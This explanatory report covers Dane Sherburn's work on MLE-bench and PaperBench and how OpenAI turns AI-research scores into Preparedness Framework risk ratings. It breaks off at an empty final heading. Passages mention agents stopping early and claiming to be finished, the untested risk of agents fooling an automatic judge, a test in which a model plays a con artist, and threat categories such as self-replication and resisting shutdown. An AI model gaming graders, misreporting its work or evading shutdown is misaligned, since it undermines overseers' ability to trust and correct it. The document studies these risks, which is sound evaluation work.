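# Dane Sherburn's work on measuring automated AI research as evidence about AI progress

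## Who Dane Sherburn is and why AI research ability is measured

Dane Sherburn is a research engineer who has worked under contract for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, building tests of what AI systems can do. He co-wrote MLE-bench (2024), which tests AI systems on past machine-learning competitions, and PaperBench (2025), which tests whether they can replicate recent research papers from scratch. Both measure how well AI systems do the work of the people who build AI systems. People who try to judge the pace of AI progress take an interest in the scores because they are evidence about how close AI is to speeding up its own development.

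Both tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so anyone can compare one system with another, or this year's systems with last year's. "Evaluation" (or "eval") is a looser word for any structured test of a model.

The systems under test are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text, including computer code, in reply to a prompt. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a command line, to complete a task. To make an agent, developers put the model inside a scaffold, a program that prompts the model, gives it tools and controls when a run ends. *When Agents Train Algorithms*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a typical loop in which the scaffold prompts the model for code, runs the code, has the model write and run a check on the result, lets it change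 the solution based on the output, and repeats these steps until the problem is solved.

An agent's benchmark score depends heavily on its scaffold as well as its model. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran the same OpenAI model in three scaffolds, and the best score was more than ten times the worst. This was partly because the agent tended to finish early in the two weaker scaffolds, sometimes within a few minutes, although it had 24 hours and was told to use them.

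An AI research engineer turns research ideas into working models by preparing data, writing the code that trains a model, running experiments and finding out why the results are bad. "AI research automation" means AI systems doing this work and the rest of what human AI researchers now do.

### Sherburn's work at OpenAI

According to a copy of Sherburn's personal page, he studied mathematics and computer science at Imperial College London and took part in the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains newcomers to AI safety research. He then lists two contract roles at OpenAI.

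One was with the Policy team, where he worked on MakeMeSay, a game in which one model receives a secret codeword and tries to get another model to say it. The first model wins only if the second says the codeword and cannot guess it afterwards. He was second author of MakeMePay, in which a model plays a con artist who tries to talk another model into handing over money, and of two tests called Bugged Tools and Twenty Questions. Another test from this period never became public. Sherburn calls the project Dangerous Capability Evaluations and notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned it in a Senate hearing. According to MATS's profile, *Steven Adler*, Adler, a co-author of MakeMeSay, led his team's evaluations of both dangerous capabilities and the ability to do useful AI research, so manipulation and research ability were part of the same portfolio from early on.

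The Policy-team test most relevant to the later work is Human-Relative MLAgentBench, which Sherburn describes as a measure of a model's ability to do AI R&D (research and development). It is named after MLAgentBench, an earlier benchmark by other researchers. Chan and colleagues describe the original as having 13 tasks, some from the machine-learning competition website Kaggle and some written for the benchmark. Each task comes with a simple working solution, and the score is how often an agent improves on that solution by at least 10%. This score is hard to interpret because a 10% gain may be trivial on one task and very difficult on another. The name of Sherburn's version suggests that it compares the agent's result with a person's, which would help with this problem. MLE-bench later made such a comparison using Kaggle's public leaderboards. It also dropped the starter solution, so agents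 start from scratch.

His other role was on the Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks from OpenAI's most advanced models. In a job advert, OpenAI described the team's task as monitoring and predicting what these models can do. The team follows the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. Sherburn designed tests for the medium and high levels of risk in the category then called model autonomy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* (2024), this category covered whether a model could copy itself beyond its developer's control, improve itself or acquire resources. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and risk ratings.

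Sherburn gives three public examples of this work. The first is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the code and a description of the fault and has to repair it. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* (2025) explains that the Preparedness team had people check the tasks because the older SWE-bench sometimes marked correct repairs as wrong or described the fault too vaguely for anyone to fix. SWE-bench Verified tests general software engineering. The other two, MLE-bench and PaperBench, are closer to research because an agent has to train models and run experiments to do well.

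### What can be credited to him

Outsiders cannot tell how much of this work is Sherburn's own. MLE-bench has twelve authors, seven of whom, including Sherburn, share equal credit and are listed in random order, so his fifth place does not indicate how much he contributed. PaperBench lists him third of thirteen and marks him as one of eight equal contributors. On SWE-bench Verified he is fifth of fourteen. His clearest individual credit is the older MakeMeSay, where he is first author.

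The system cards are no more specific. The o3-mini card lists him among the "Preparedness Collaborators", apart from OpenAI's core Preparedness staff, and the GPT-4o card includes him in a long list of contributors. He also says he contributed to the card for o1, another OpenAI model. Four colleagues, Chan Jun Shern, Oliver Jaffe, James Aung and Giulio Starace, are listed with him on both the o3-mini and GPT-4o cards and on all three benchmarks. They look like a small standing group that built one test after another, which is a good reason to treat the arguments in the papers as the group's.

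Sherburn's page has no prediction about the pace of AI, and none under his name is easy to find elsewhere. This is a little surprising, since he recommends the forecasting site Metaculus to his readers and designed Fermi Poker, a game for practising predictions under uncertainty.

The MLE-bench team wrote jointly about the direction of progress but gave no dates or probabilities. In their paper, Chan and colleagues noted that SWE-bench scores had been rising steadily and thought MLE-bench might see similarly rapid progress, which they gave as a reason to start measuring early. The slides that Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues prepared for *MLE-bench* at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, end with the line "AI-developing-AI is quickly improving". On the same slide, they acknowledge that agents were not yet solving the hardest competitions, which call for novel research.

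### Why measure research ability at all

One of OpenAI's simpler ways of testing research ability was to give models its own job interview. The GPT-4o card reports scores on the company's coding questions for research engineers and on a multiple-choice paper. By early 2025 the coding half of this test was close to useless, because o3-mini, a small model, solved 92% of the questions on a single attempt. OpenAI cautioned against taking that for research skill: an interview question takes about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes anywhere from a month to more than a year. The same model solved none of the tasks that OpenAI drew from code changes its own employees had made. (The company suspected that o3-mini had followed instructions poorly and muddled the format for calling its tools, so the zero may understate what it could do.)

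Interview scores therefore no longer showed whether a model could do the job, and testing that required longer tasks. MLE-bench gives an agent up to 24 hours for each competition, and a human expert would need at least several days to replicate a paper in PaperBench. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed in *RE-Bench*, a similar benchmark from the evaluation group METR, that AI companies' safety policies single out the automation of AI research as a capability to anticipate, but that hardly anyone had built evaluations for it.

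This capability matters in particular because it could create a feedback loop. People now write much of the code that trains new models, and the supply of skilled people is limited. In the ethics statement of their paper, Chan and colleagues consider agents that can do open-ended research well enough to improve their own training code. Such agents could advance the most capable models much faster than human researchers do, and new methods might then arrive faster than anyone could understand their effects. A developer could end up with a model capable of catastrophic harm while work on securing, controlling and aligning it (making it pursue what people intend) had fallen behind.

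Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern in *PaperBench*, although their benchmark tests replication, which in itself adds nothing new to the field. An agent that can rebuild a state-of-the-art method from a written description might also refine that method, and then refine the result. The researchers warn in their impact statement that if each generation of models quickly follows the last, developers may release systems with very little time for risk assessment, governance or safety work.

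Both groups also see benefits in agents that can do machine-learning research, which could speed up work on AI safety and alignment. Chan and colleagues expect that such agents could also speed up healthcare and climate science and help the economy grow through new products.

That last benefit complicates the argument, because safety need not fall behind, however fast the field moves, if automation helps safety research as much as it helps everything else. The danger depends on capabilities gaining more from automation than safety does, which neither paper argues for at any length. One plausible reason to expect this is that improvements in a model's capabilities often show up as higher test scores, which give an agent a clear target, whereas safety is much harder to score.

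The case also depends on a link between doing well on the benchmarks and being able to do research. Chan and colleagues believe that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Starace and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that a high score on PaperBench would suggest a "non-trivial capacity" for such work.

The step from a high score to research ability is the weaker part of the argument, at least for MLE-bench, and the paper itself gives the main reason. Kaggle competitions come with a clear problem statement, clean data and a metric to optimise. Real AI research may have no clear problem statement, and choosing the data and the metric is part of the job. MLE-bench argues that the competitions still exercise many of the core skills, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and debugging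 models that perform badly. It also calls for more evaluations, especially ones closer to the daily work of researchers who train large language models. PaperBench, which shares several authors with MLE-bench and uses only papers from a 2024 conference, partly meets that request.

### Who the scores are for

Both papers suggest that their results could inform assessments of model autonomy under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, autonomous capabilities under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and machine-learning R&D under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In these policies, each company sets out in advance which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. It then needs a way to tell when a model has acquired them, which a benchmark of research ability could provide.

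The papers offer the tests for this purpose but do not report that Anthropic or Google DeepMind had agreed to use them. Sherburn writes that the benchmarks have since appeared in system cards from all three companies. OpenAI used MLE-bench from the start to track progress towards models that improve themselves, and said that a key goal of its Preparedness team's autonomy work was to find out whether and when models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer.

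If AI begins to speed up AI research, people inside the companies where it happens will probably notice first. This was a further reason to publish the tests instead of keeping them in-house. Chan and colleagues released their code partly to make such acceleration at research labs more visible to outsiders. Starace and colleagues also hope that an open benchmark will help people evaluate, monitor and forecast how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. They make no forecast themselves, but others can use their benchmark to track scores from one model to the next.

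## How MLE-bench and PaperBench produce a score

MLE-bench and PaperBench both give an agent a task, a computer with a GPU (the kind of chip that trains AI models) and a time limit, then grade the files it produces. A score of 20% on MLE-bench means that one attempt in five would have won a medal, while the same score on PaperBench means that the average attempt met a fifth of the grading criteria, weighted by importance.

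### How an agent wins a medal on MLE-bench

On Kaggle, people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions, for example about which tissue scans show cancer, and a leaderboard ranks them on a fixed metric. Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished competitions. They dropped those that Kaggle vets less carefully, which left 586, and reviewed the rest by hand. They kept 75 that required modern machine-learning skills, had a clear description and used a metric the team could compute itself.

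The team also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The estimates were under two hours for 22 competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for the other 15. The 22 easy ones make up MLE-bench Lite, a cheaper version of the test that many outside teams now use.

Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret even after a competition ends. In those cases the team held back part of the public training data, usually 10%, as a new test set, so agents and people are scored on slightly different tests. To keep their scores comparable, the team checked that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on both test sets.

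For each attempt, the agent receives the competition's description and data and has 24 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU. It has to train a model and use it to write a file of predictions. It may not fill in the answers from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions. It can check the file's format any number of times, but it isn't shown its score. When time is up, a grading program scores the file and works out where it would have placed on the competition's final leaderboard.

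The rank needed for a medal depends on how many teams took part. An attempt earns bronze by placing in the top 40% if there were fewer than 250 teams, but in the top 10% if there were 1,000 or more. The medal rate is the share of attempts that earn at least bronze, normally averaged over three runs of the whole set of competitions. A rate of 100% would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had ever won medals in as many as 75 Kaggle competitions. Agents have one advantage over the original competitors because they can use techniques invented since.

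A pass mark like this hides how far below it an agent scored. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the example of a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs, where 150 teams have a perfect score of 1, so an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. An agent that climbs from the bottom of a leaderboard to just below bronze also gets no credit.

### The 2024 results

The best result in the original paper was from OpenAI's o1-preview, which won a medal in 16.9% of attempts using a scaffold called AIDE. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of attempts, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6% and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 3.0%.

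GPT-4o scored 8.7% in the AIDE scaffold, 4.4% in OpenHands and 0.8% in MLAB. AIDE's developers built it for Kaggle competitions. It keeps a tree of candidate solutions and repeatedly prompts the model to improve them until time runs out or the tree holds 500 candidates. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose scaffolds, which leave more decisions to the model and so more ways to go wrong. In MLAB, for instance, the agent often opened files thousands of lines long, which used up the amount of text the model could take in at once. Between 44% and 55% of attempts ended in a valid file in all three scaffolds, so AIDE's lead came mostly from better solutions.

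Extra time and hardware helped less than one might expect. With 100 hours instead of 24, GPT-4o's score in AIDE rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, and many of its medals came in the first couple of hours. A second GPU made no clear difference, and the team found no sign in the several logs they read that the agent had tried to use it. Without any GPU, the score was 9.1%. GPT-4o's own choices probably limited it more than the hardware did.

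### What repeated attempts add

Chan and colleagues also measured how much it helps to try again. Their statistic, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a competition and c of them win a medal. If someone picks k of those attempts at random, the chance that all of them are failures is the number of ways to choose k from the n − c failures, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one medal, and the benchmark averages the result over all competitions:

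$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{competitions}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

If 3 of 16 runs in a competition win a medal, pass@1 is 3/16, or 19%. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 of the 16 runs, and 1,287 of them contain only failures. The chance that all eight attempts fail is therefore 10%, so pass@8 is 90%.

The team ran o1-preview 16 times on each competition. Its pass@1 over the whole benchmark was 16.9%, close to the 19% in this example. Its pass@8, the share of competitions in which it would win at least one medal in eight attempts, was 34.1%. If its chance of a medal had been 16.9% in every competition, pass@8 would have been about 77%, so it must have won medals often in some competitions and hardly ever in most of the others. The official leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain is consistent with this. It lists o1-preview's medal rate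 as 36% on the easy competitions, about 8% on the medium ones and about 12% on the hard ones.

Pass@8 can overstate what a user would get from running the agent eight times, because somebody would still have to pick the winning file without seeing the hidden scores.

### Did the models remember the answers?

All 75 competitions are public, and winners often post their methods, so a model's training data may include the test material or its solutions. This can inflate the model's score, a problem called contamination. Chan and colleagues looked for it in two ways. They first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition by computing the average probability it gave to each successive piece of text in the competition page and its five most popular discussion posts. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. GPT-4o did no better on the competitions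 with higher average probabilities.

They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove each competition's name, any mention of Kaggle and any other details that might help the model recognize the competition. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

These checks are fairly convincing for GPT-4o. They don't cover o1-preview, which had the best score, or any later model, and the paper doesn't guarantee that the results will hold for future models. Rewriting a competition's description leaves its data unchanged, so a model might still recognise the competition from its files. A separate program compared the winning code with popular public solutions and found no plagiarism, but it wouldn't detect an agent that borrowed only their general strategy.

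On MLE-bench's code page, Chan and colleagues now list eleven competitions with known problems, including four whose files give away answers. One of the four asks agents to predict whether a request for free pizza succeeded, but its data include a field naming the giver, if known, which reveals that the request succeeded. The four known leaks can add at most about five percentage points to a score. The team has put off repairs until the benchmark's second version to avoid invalidating existing entries.

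### How PaperBench grades a replication

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected for a talk or a special mention. The agent receives one paper and some clarifications from its authors. It must write all the code from scratch, including a script that runs the experiments from beginning to end. It can use the web, but not the authors' code or anyone else's replication. A program searches the logs for forbidden web addresses, and the team gave a score of zero to the 10 runs, out of 646, that had used them.

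When the agent finishes, the team copies its code to a clean machine and runs the script there. This makes it much harder to pass off numbers typed in by hand as experimental results.

A language model judge then grades the outcome against a rubric that the agent never sees. Each rubric is a tree whose top node represents the whole replication. The nodes below it represent the paper's main contributions, and the branches keep dividing until they reach single criteria that a submission either passes or fails. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these criteria in total. Each rubric took several weeks to write, in collaboration with one of the paper's authors.

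Each criterion checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. Every branch is weighted by importance, and the score at any point above the criteria is the weighted average of the scores just below it. The score at the top is the Replication Score.

Suppose a paper has two contributions, a new method (weight 3) and an experiment that removes one part of the method (weight 1). Each has three criteria: correct code (weight 1), a successful run (weight 1) and matching results (weight 2). An agent writes correct code for both but gets only the new method to run, and the results don't match the paper's. The new method scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 50%. The experiment scores (1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 25%. The Replication Score is (3 × 50% + 1 × 25%) / 4, or about 44%.

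This imaginary agent reproduced none of the paper's findings and still scored 44%. PaperBench gives partial credit so that scores rise gradually as agents improve, but this means that a Replication Score is not the share of results an agent reproduced.

### The 2025 results and the comparison with people

In the main experiment, each agent had up to 12 hours and one A10 GPU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%, and no other model reached 10%. Most models stopped early and reported either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve.

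The team then tried a scaffold, IterativeAgent, that stops the model from quitting and prompts it to work in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, which reversed their ranking. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models.

For a human comparison, PaperBench recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. Three people tried to replicate each of four papers. They worked part-time and could use assistants such as ChatGPT. On the three papers where the comparison ran for the full 48 hours, the human score was 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1.

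The human figure is the best of three attempts, and after the first week only the person in the lead on each paper continued. The o1 figure is an average over repeated runs. So the gap between a typical PhD and o1 was probably smaller than the difference between these figures.

In an extended 36-hour run, o1 was ahead at first because it could write a lot of code within an hour, while the people were probably still reading the paper. After that its score hardly moved, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. The researchers think o1 couldn't work out how to improve its code. The rubric may have exaggerated the early lead, because correct code earns points before any experiment has worked. The remaining points require running experiments, finding out why they fail and trying again.

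### How far to trust the judge

Grading one replication by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so PaperBench needs an automatic judge. For each criterion, the judge reads the paper, the rubric and the ten files that seem most relevant, then marks the criterion pass or fail. To test the judge, the researchers graded attempts at five papers themselves and compared their verdicts with the judge's. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which penalises both false passes and missed passes and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. With o3-mini as the judge, F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The judge disagreed with the human graders on about one criterion in six.

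The judge's mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out over hundreds of criteria, but a judge that is too lenient would inflate every score. The team also had not tested what happens when an agent writes its submission to fool the judge.

Both benchmarks are expensive to run. One pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU hours, and the recommended three passes take 5,400. On PaperBench, a 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, and grading added $66 per paper. Starace and colleagues therefore released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which checks whether the code looks correct without running it. It needs no GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper.

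Scores on PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version, are a poor guide to scores on the full benchmark. Across o1's attempts, the correlation between the two was 0.48, so one explains less than a quarter of the variation in the other. Code-Dev scores are also much higher: with the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

### Scores by outside teams since publication

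MLE-bench scores are now far higher than they were in 2024. The top entry on the official leaderboard scored 77.8% but carries a warning about leaked answers. The best entry without that warning had reached 61.3% by February 2026. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results on all 75 competitions. Its system, built on Google's Gemini models, won medals in 70.7% of competitions in 24 hours, equal to the best earlier result listed in the paper, and in 76.0% in 48 hours.

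Outside teams have made slower progress on PaperBench, and few run the full test. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent outside score, 33.7%, for a system called AiScientist. In November, *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 29.9% at a cost of only $7.91 per paper.

| Test | Scaffold and model | Date | Compute per task | Score | Source |
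|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | AIDE, o1-preview | October 2024 | one A10, 24 hours | 16.9% | Chan and colleagues |
| MLE-bench | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 12 hours | 61.3% | Chan and colleagues |
| MLE-bench | Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | November 2026 | one A100, 24 hours | 70.7% | Chen, Peng and colleagues |
| MLE-bench | Pro² Agent, same models | November 2026 | one A100, 48 hours | 76.0% | Chen, Peng and colleagues |
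| PaperBench | BasicAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | one A10, 12 hours | 21.0% | Starace and colleagues |
| PaperBench | AiScientist, GLM-5 | April 2026 | one H20, 24 hours | 33.7% | Chen, Chen and colleagues |
| PaperBench | CLEAR, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | November 2026 | one A800, 24 hours | 29.9% | Liu and colleagues |

Better models account for only part of these gains. Famou-Agent scored 43.6% on the MLE-bench leaderboard in October 2025. Its second version scored 59.6% in December with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same 24 hours. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on MLE-bench Lite. Their scaffold makes the agent list the likely limits on its performance and look up possible remedies before it writes a full solution. With this scaffold, the first complete solutions won medals 57.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% when the same models went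 straight to coding.

Other teams report similar effects on the Lite version. In *MLExpert* (2026), one small model won medals in 47.0% of tasks with the team's own scaffold and 36.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. The system in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) scored 40.9% from a cold start and 77.3% over a campaign that carried forward skills it had already learned, so the second figure no longer measures how an agent does on a problem it hasn't seen before.

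The medals also seem to have become more predictable. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), the system of that name won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%), and won none in the other 21. Chen, Peng and colleagues list its average for a single run as 70.2%. If both figures describe the same runs, ScienceFlow won nearly every time in those 54 competitions, and extra attempts raised its score by only 1.8 percentage points, whereas they doubled o1-preview's score in 2024.

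Scores from different teams are hard to compare because each team changes the conditions. The Pro² Agent figures come from one run per time limit instead of the recommended three, on a more powerful GPU than the original A10. The agent also researches methods on the web. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71%, which is six medals in seven selected competitions. *Praxist* (2026) excludes public leaderboard entries from its comparisons because they come from runs under different conventions.

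GLM-5, a 2026 model, scored 22.6% on PaperBench with the same basic scaffold that Starace and colleagues used, and AiScientist's scaffold added 11 points to that. AiScientist keeps its plans, code and records of failed experiments in shared files, so that a later step can pick up where an earlier one stopped. Without these files, its score fell by 6.4 points, with the largest losses in the later rounds of improvement, where o1 had stalled.

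The averages combine scores that vary widely between papers. With GLM-5, AiScientist scored 61% on a paper about a statistical method and 8% on one about fine-tuning reinforcement-learning models. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, averaged 29.5% but scored 1.5% on the same reinforcement-learning paper. None of these runs used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the scores probably understate what agents can now do.

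Both 2026 teams used GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of o3-mini, so part of the rise from 21.0% could come from the change in grading. Contamination is also a bigger worry now. Starace and colleagues thought it mostly didn't affect the models of early 2025 because the papers were so new, but the authors' code for almost all the papers is online, and newer models have had more chance to learn from it.

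Grading now costs more than running the agent. AiScientist spent about $12 per paper with GLM-5, while grading all 20 papers cost $832, or about $42 each. This pushes teams towards Code-Dev, where scores are much higher. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% on Code-Dev with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 73.5% for a rival system, DeepCode. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's attempts that would convert 73.7% to roughly 38% on the full test, but the correlation is so weak that this estimate is little better than a guess.

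Some teams also use a cheaper judge. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) uses Code-Dev because full grading is expensive, and it uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge. When Starace and colleagues compared that model's grading with human grading, its F1 score was 0.59, not far above random guessing.

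## How OpenAI turned the scores into a risk rating

OpenAI uses a score on MLE-bench or PaperBench as one piece of evidence for a model's risk rating, which determines the safeguards the model needs. The rules are in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023. It published the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April of that year, and its system cards from late 2026 still use that version's categories and thresholds.

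### From "model autonomy" to "AI self-improvement"

The first version's model autonomy category, which Sherburn designed tests for, grouped self-improvement with self-copying and acquiring resources. A model could have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it could be excellent at research engineering and still have no way to pay for the servers it would need to run on its own.

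In 2025 OpenAI split the model autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement, the ability to accelerate AI research, became a Tracked Category, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. OpenAI measures all three Tracked Categories before major releases because it thinks they could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The other two parts became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but which have no thresholds of their own. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction. The other is autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, spread and resist shutdown.

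OpenAI explained that self-improvement needs separate tests and carries a separate risk, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track. OpenAI thought its account of how the other two could cause harm was not yet mature enough.

The second version also dropped the ratings "Low" and "Medium", which OpenAI said had played no part in how it carried out the work. In January 2025, three months before that change, o3-mini had become the first OpenAI model rated Medium for model autonomy.

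A model now reaches High for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development, which OpenAI defines by two alternative tests:

- **A leading indicator:** the model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
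- **A lagging indicator:** the model brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

The High threshold for self-improvement is mainly an early warning. The only safeguard listed specifically for it is tighter security, whereas High for cybersecurity also calls for protection against misuse and against a misaligned model. A High rating in any Tracked Category still requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI reasons that research may be starting to accelerate at this point, so the company needs to have made real progress on the safety work that Critical would demand. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified sufficient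 safeguards and security controls.

### How a score reaches a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests that stand in for the dangerous capability. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. It then tests a version of the model that rarely refuses the tasks, using the highest settings and the best scaffolds available. Better scaffolds may appear later, so OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is sensible because GPT-4o's score on MLE-bench depended heavily on the scaffold.

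The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a closer investigation, for instance by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a second report on the planned safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

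The group bases the rating on all the evidence, including how reliable each test is, rather than on any single score. So it can discount a high score from a flawed benchmark or worry about a model that narrowly misses a cut-off.

Deciding whether a model meets the definition of High requires some judgement, because the definition concerns the model's effect on a company of researchers, while MLE-bench and PaperBench measure what an agent achieves by itself. The effect on the company also depends on how many agents each researcher can run, how much of the agents' work needs checking, and whether engineering was holding the research back.

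In practice, OpenAI has used a simpler version of the threshold. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, describes High as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. This version is much easier to test with a set of tasks, but a company could gain little from a model that good, or a great deal from many copies of a weaker one.

### The benchmarks in the system cards

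The GPT-5.2-Codex card, from December 2025, includes both benchmarks that Sherburn co-wrote. OpenAI used 30 MLE-bench competitions, which it chose for interest and variety from those under 50 gigabytes and ten hours. It also used 10 PaperBench papers, chosen from those that need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. If the ten-hour limit refers to the MLE-bench team's estimates of engineering time, it excludes the 15 hardest competitions. OpenAI also turned off web browsing, which the original PaperBench test allows. The scores are therefore useful for comparing OpenAI's models with each other, but they aren't comparable to results on the full benchmarks.

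Two further tests came from OpenAI's own work. One used employees' code changes, as a test in the o3-mini card had. The other, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consisted of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model received the old code and experimental records and had to explain what had gone wrong.

GPT-5.2-Codex had mixed results on the four tests. It got the best PaperBench score of any OpenAI model up to then, but did worse than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on MLE-bench. It equalled GPT-5.2-Thinking on the employees' code changes and was about level with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the delayed projects. OpenAI concluded that these results were enough to rule out a High rating.

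OpenAI later dropped PaperBench from its self-improvement tests and replaced the original MLE-bench with a new version. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses a suite that OpenAI introduced earlier that year with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wanted realistic, end-to-end tasks that only newer models could attempt. It was also dissatisfied with two older tests, because models were close to the maximum score on Monorepo-Bench and some problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A turned out to be impossible under the test conditions.

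Neither complaint concerns PaperBench, and OpenAI gives no separate reason for leaving it out. It seems unlikely that the test was too easy if OpenAI's models scored near the roughly 30% that outside teams reported in 2026. Cost, contamination and doubts about the automatic judge are plausible reasons. By December 2025 OpenAI had also dropped SWE-bench Verified, another test Sherburn worked on, which measures software repair, from the self-improvement tests. Neither the GPT-5.2-Codex card nor the GPT-6 Astra card lists it there.

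MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative original competitions and replaced the others with problems from 2025 and 2026, so models are less likely to have already seen the solutions. Agents can now submit up to three times and see their scores on the test data. The original benchmark hid these scores until the end.

The scoring has changed even more. OpenAI first uses a system with a lot of extra computing to produce a range of good solutions to each problem. It then runs the agent without the extra computing and reports where the agent's solution ranks among them. This ranking still shows differences between models when nearly all of them would win a medal, but it no longer compares the agent with human competitors. OpenAI says scores on the new version are closer to the maximum than they were on the original, but that the new version is more informative.

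The other four tests in the suite are closer to the daily work of an AI company. In one, agents write and speed up kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, for OpenAI's hardware. In another, PostTrainBench Lite, an agent has five hours and one GPU to improve a small model that has had only its initial training. The agent's score is the share of the gap it closes between that model and a version the model's developers trained to follow instructions.

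In the test called NanoGPT, the agent has to make a small language model train faster. If the original training run takes time $t_{\text{baseline}}$ and the agent's version takes $t_{\text{trial}}$, the score is

$$\frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}}$$

with anything below zero counted as zero. A score of 50% means that the agent halved the training time. The best human solution scores 72.38%. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautioned that a small training run doesn't show an ability to design and manage one at the scale of its most advanced models.

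The fifth test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of 41, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. The company regards debugging as an early sign of research ability because it requires searching through a lot of information but not building anything new.

| Date | Model | Tests in the card | Reported result | Self-improvement rating |
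|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o3-mini | MLE-bench, OpenAI code changes | solved none of the code changes | Medium, for model autonomy |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 30 MLE-bench competitions, 10 PaperBench papers, two internal tests | OpenAI's best score on PaperBench, but not on MLE-bench | below High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | MLE-Bench Revised and four others, without PaperBench | 78.05% on debugging | below High |
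| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | separate groups of tests for the High threshold and for information | did not meet the High threshold | below High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | same groups as GPT-6.2 Sol | met the High threshold | High |

### The first High rating

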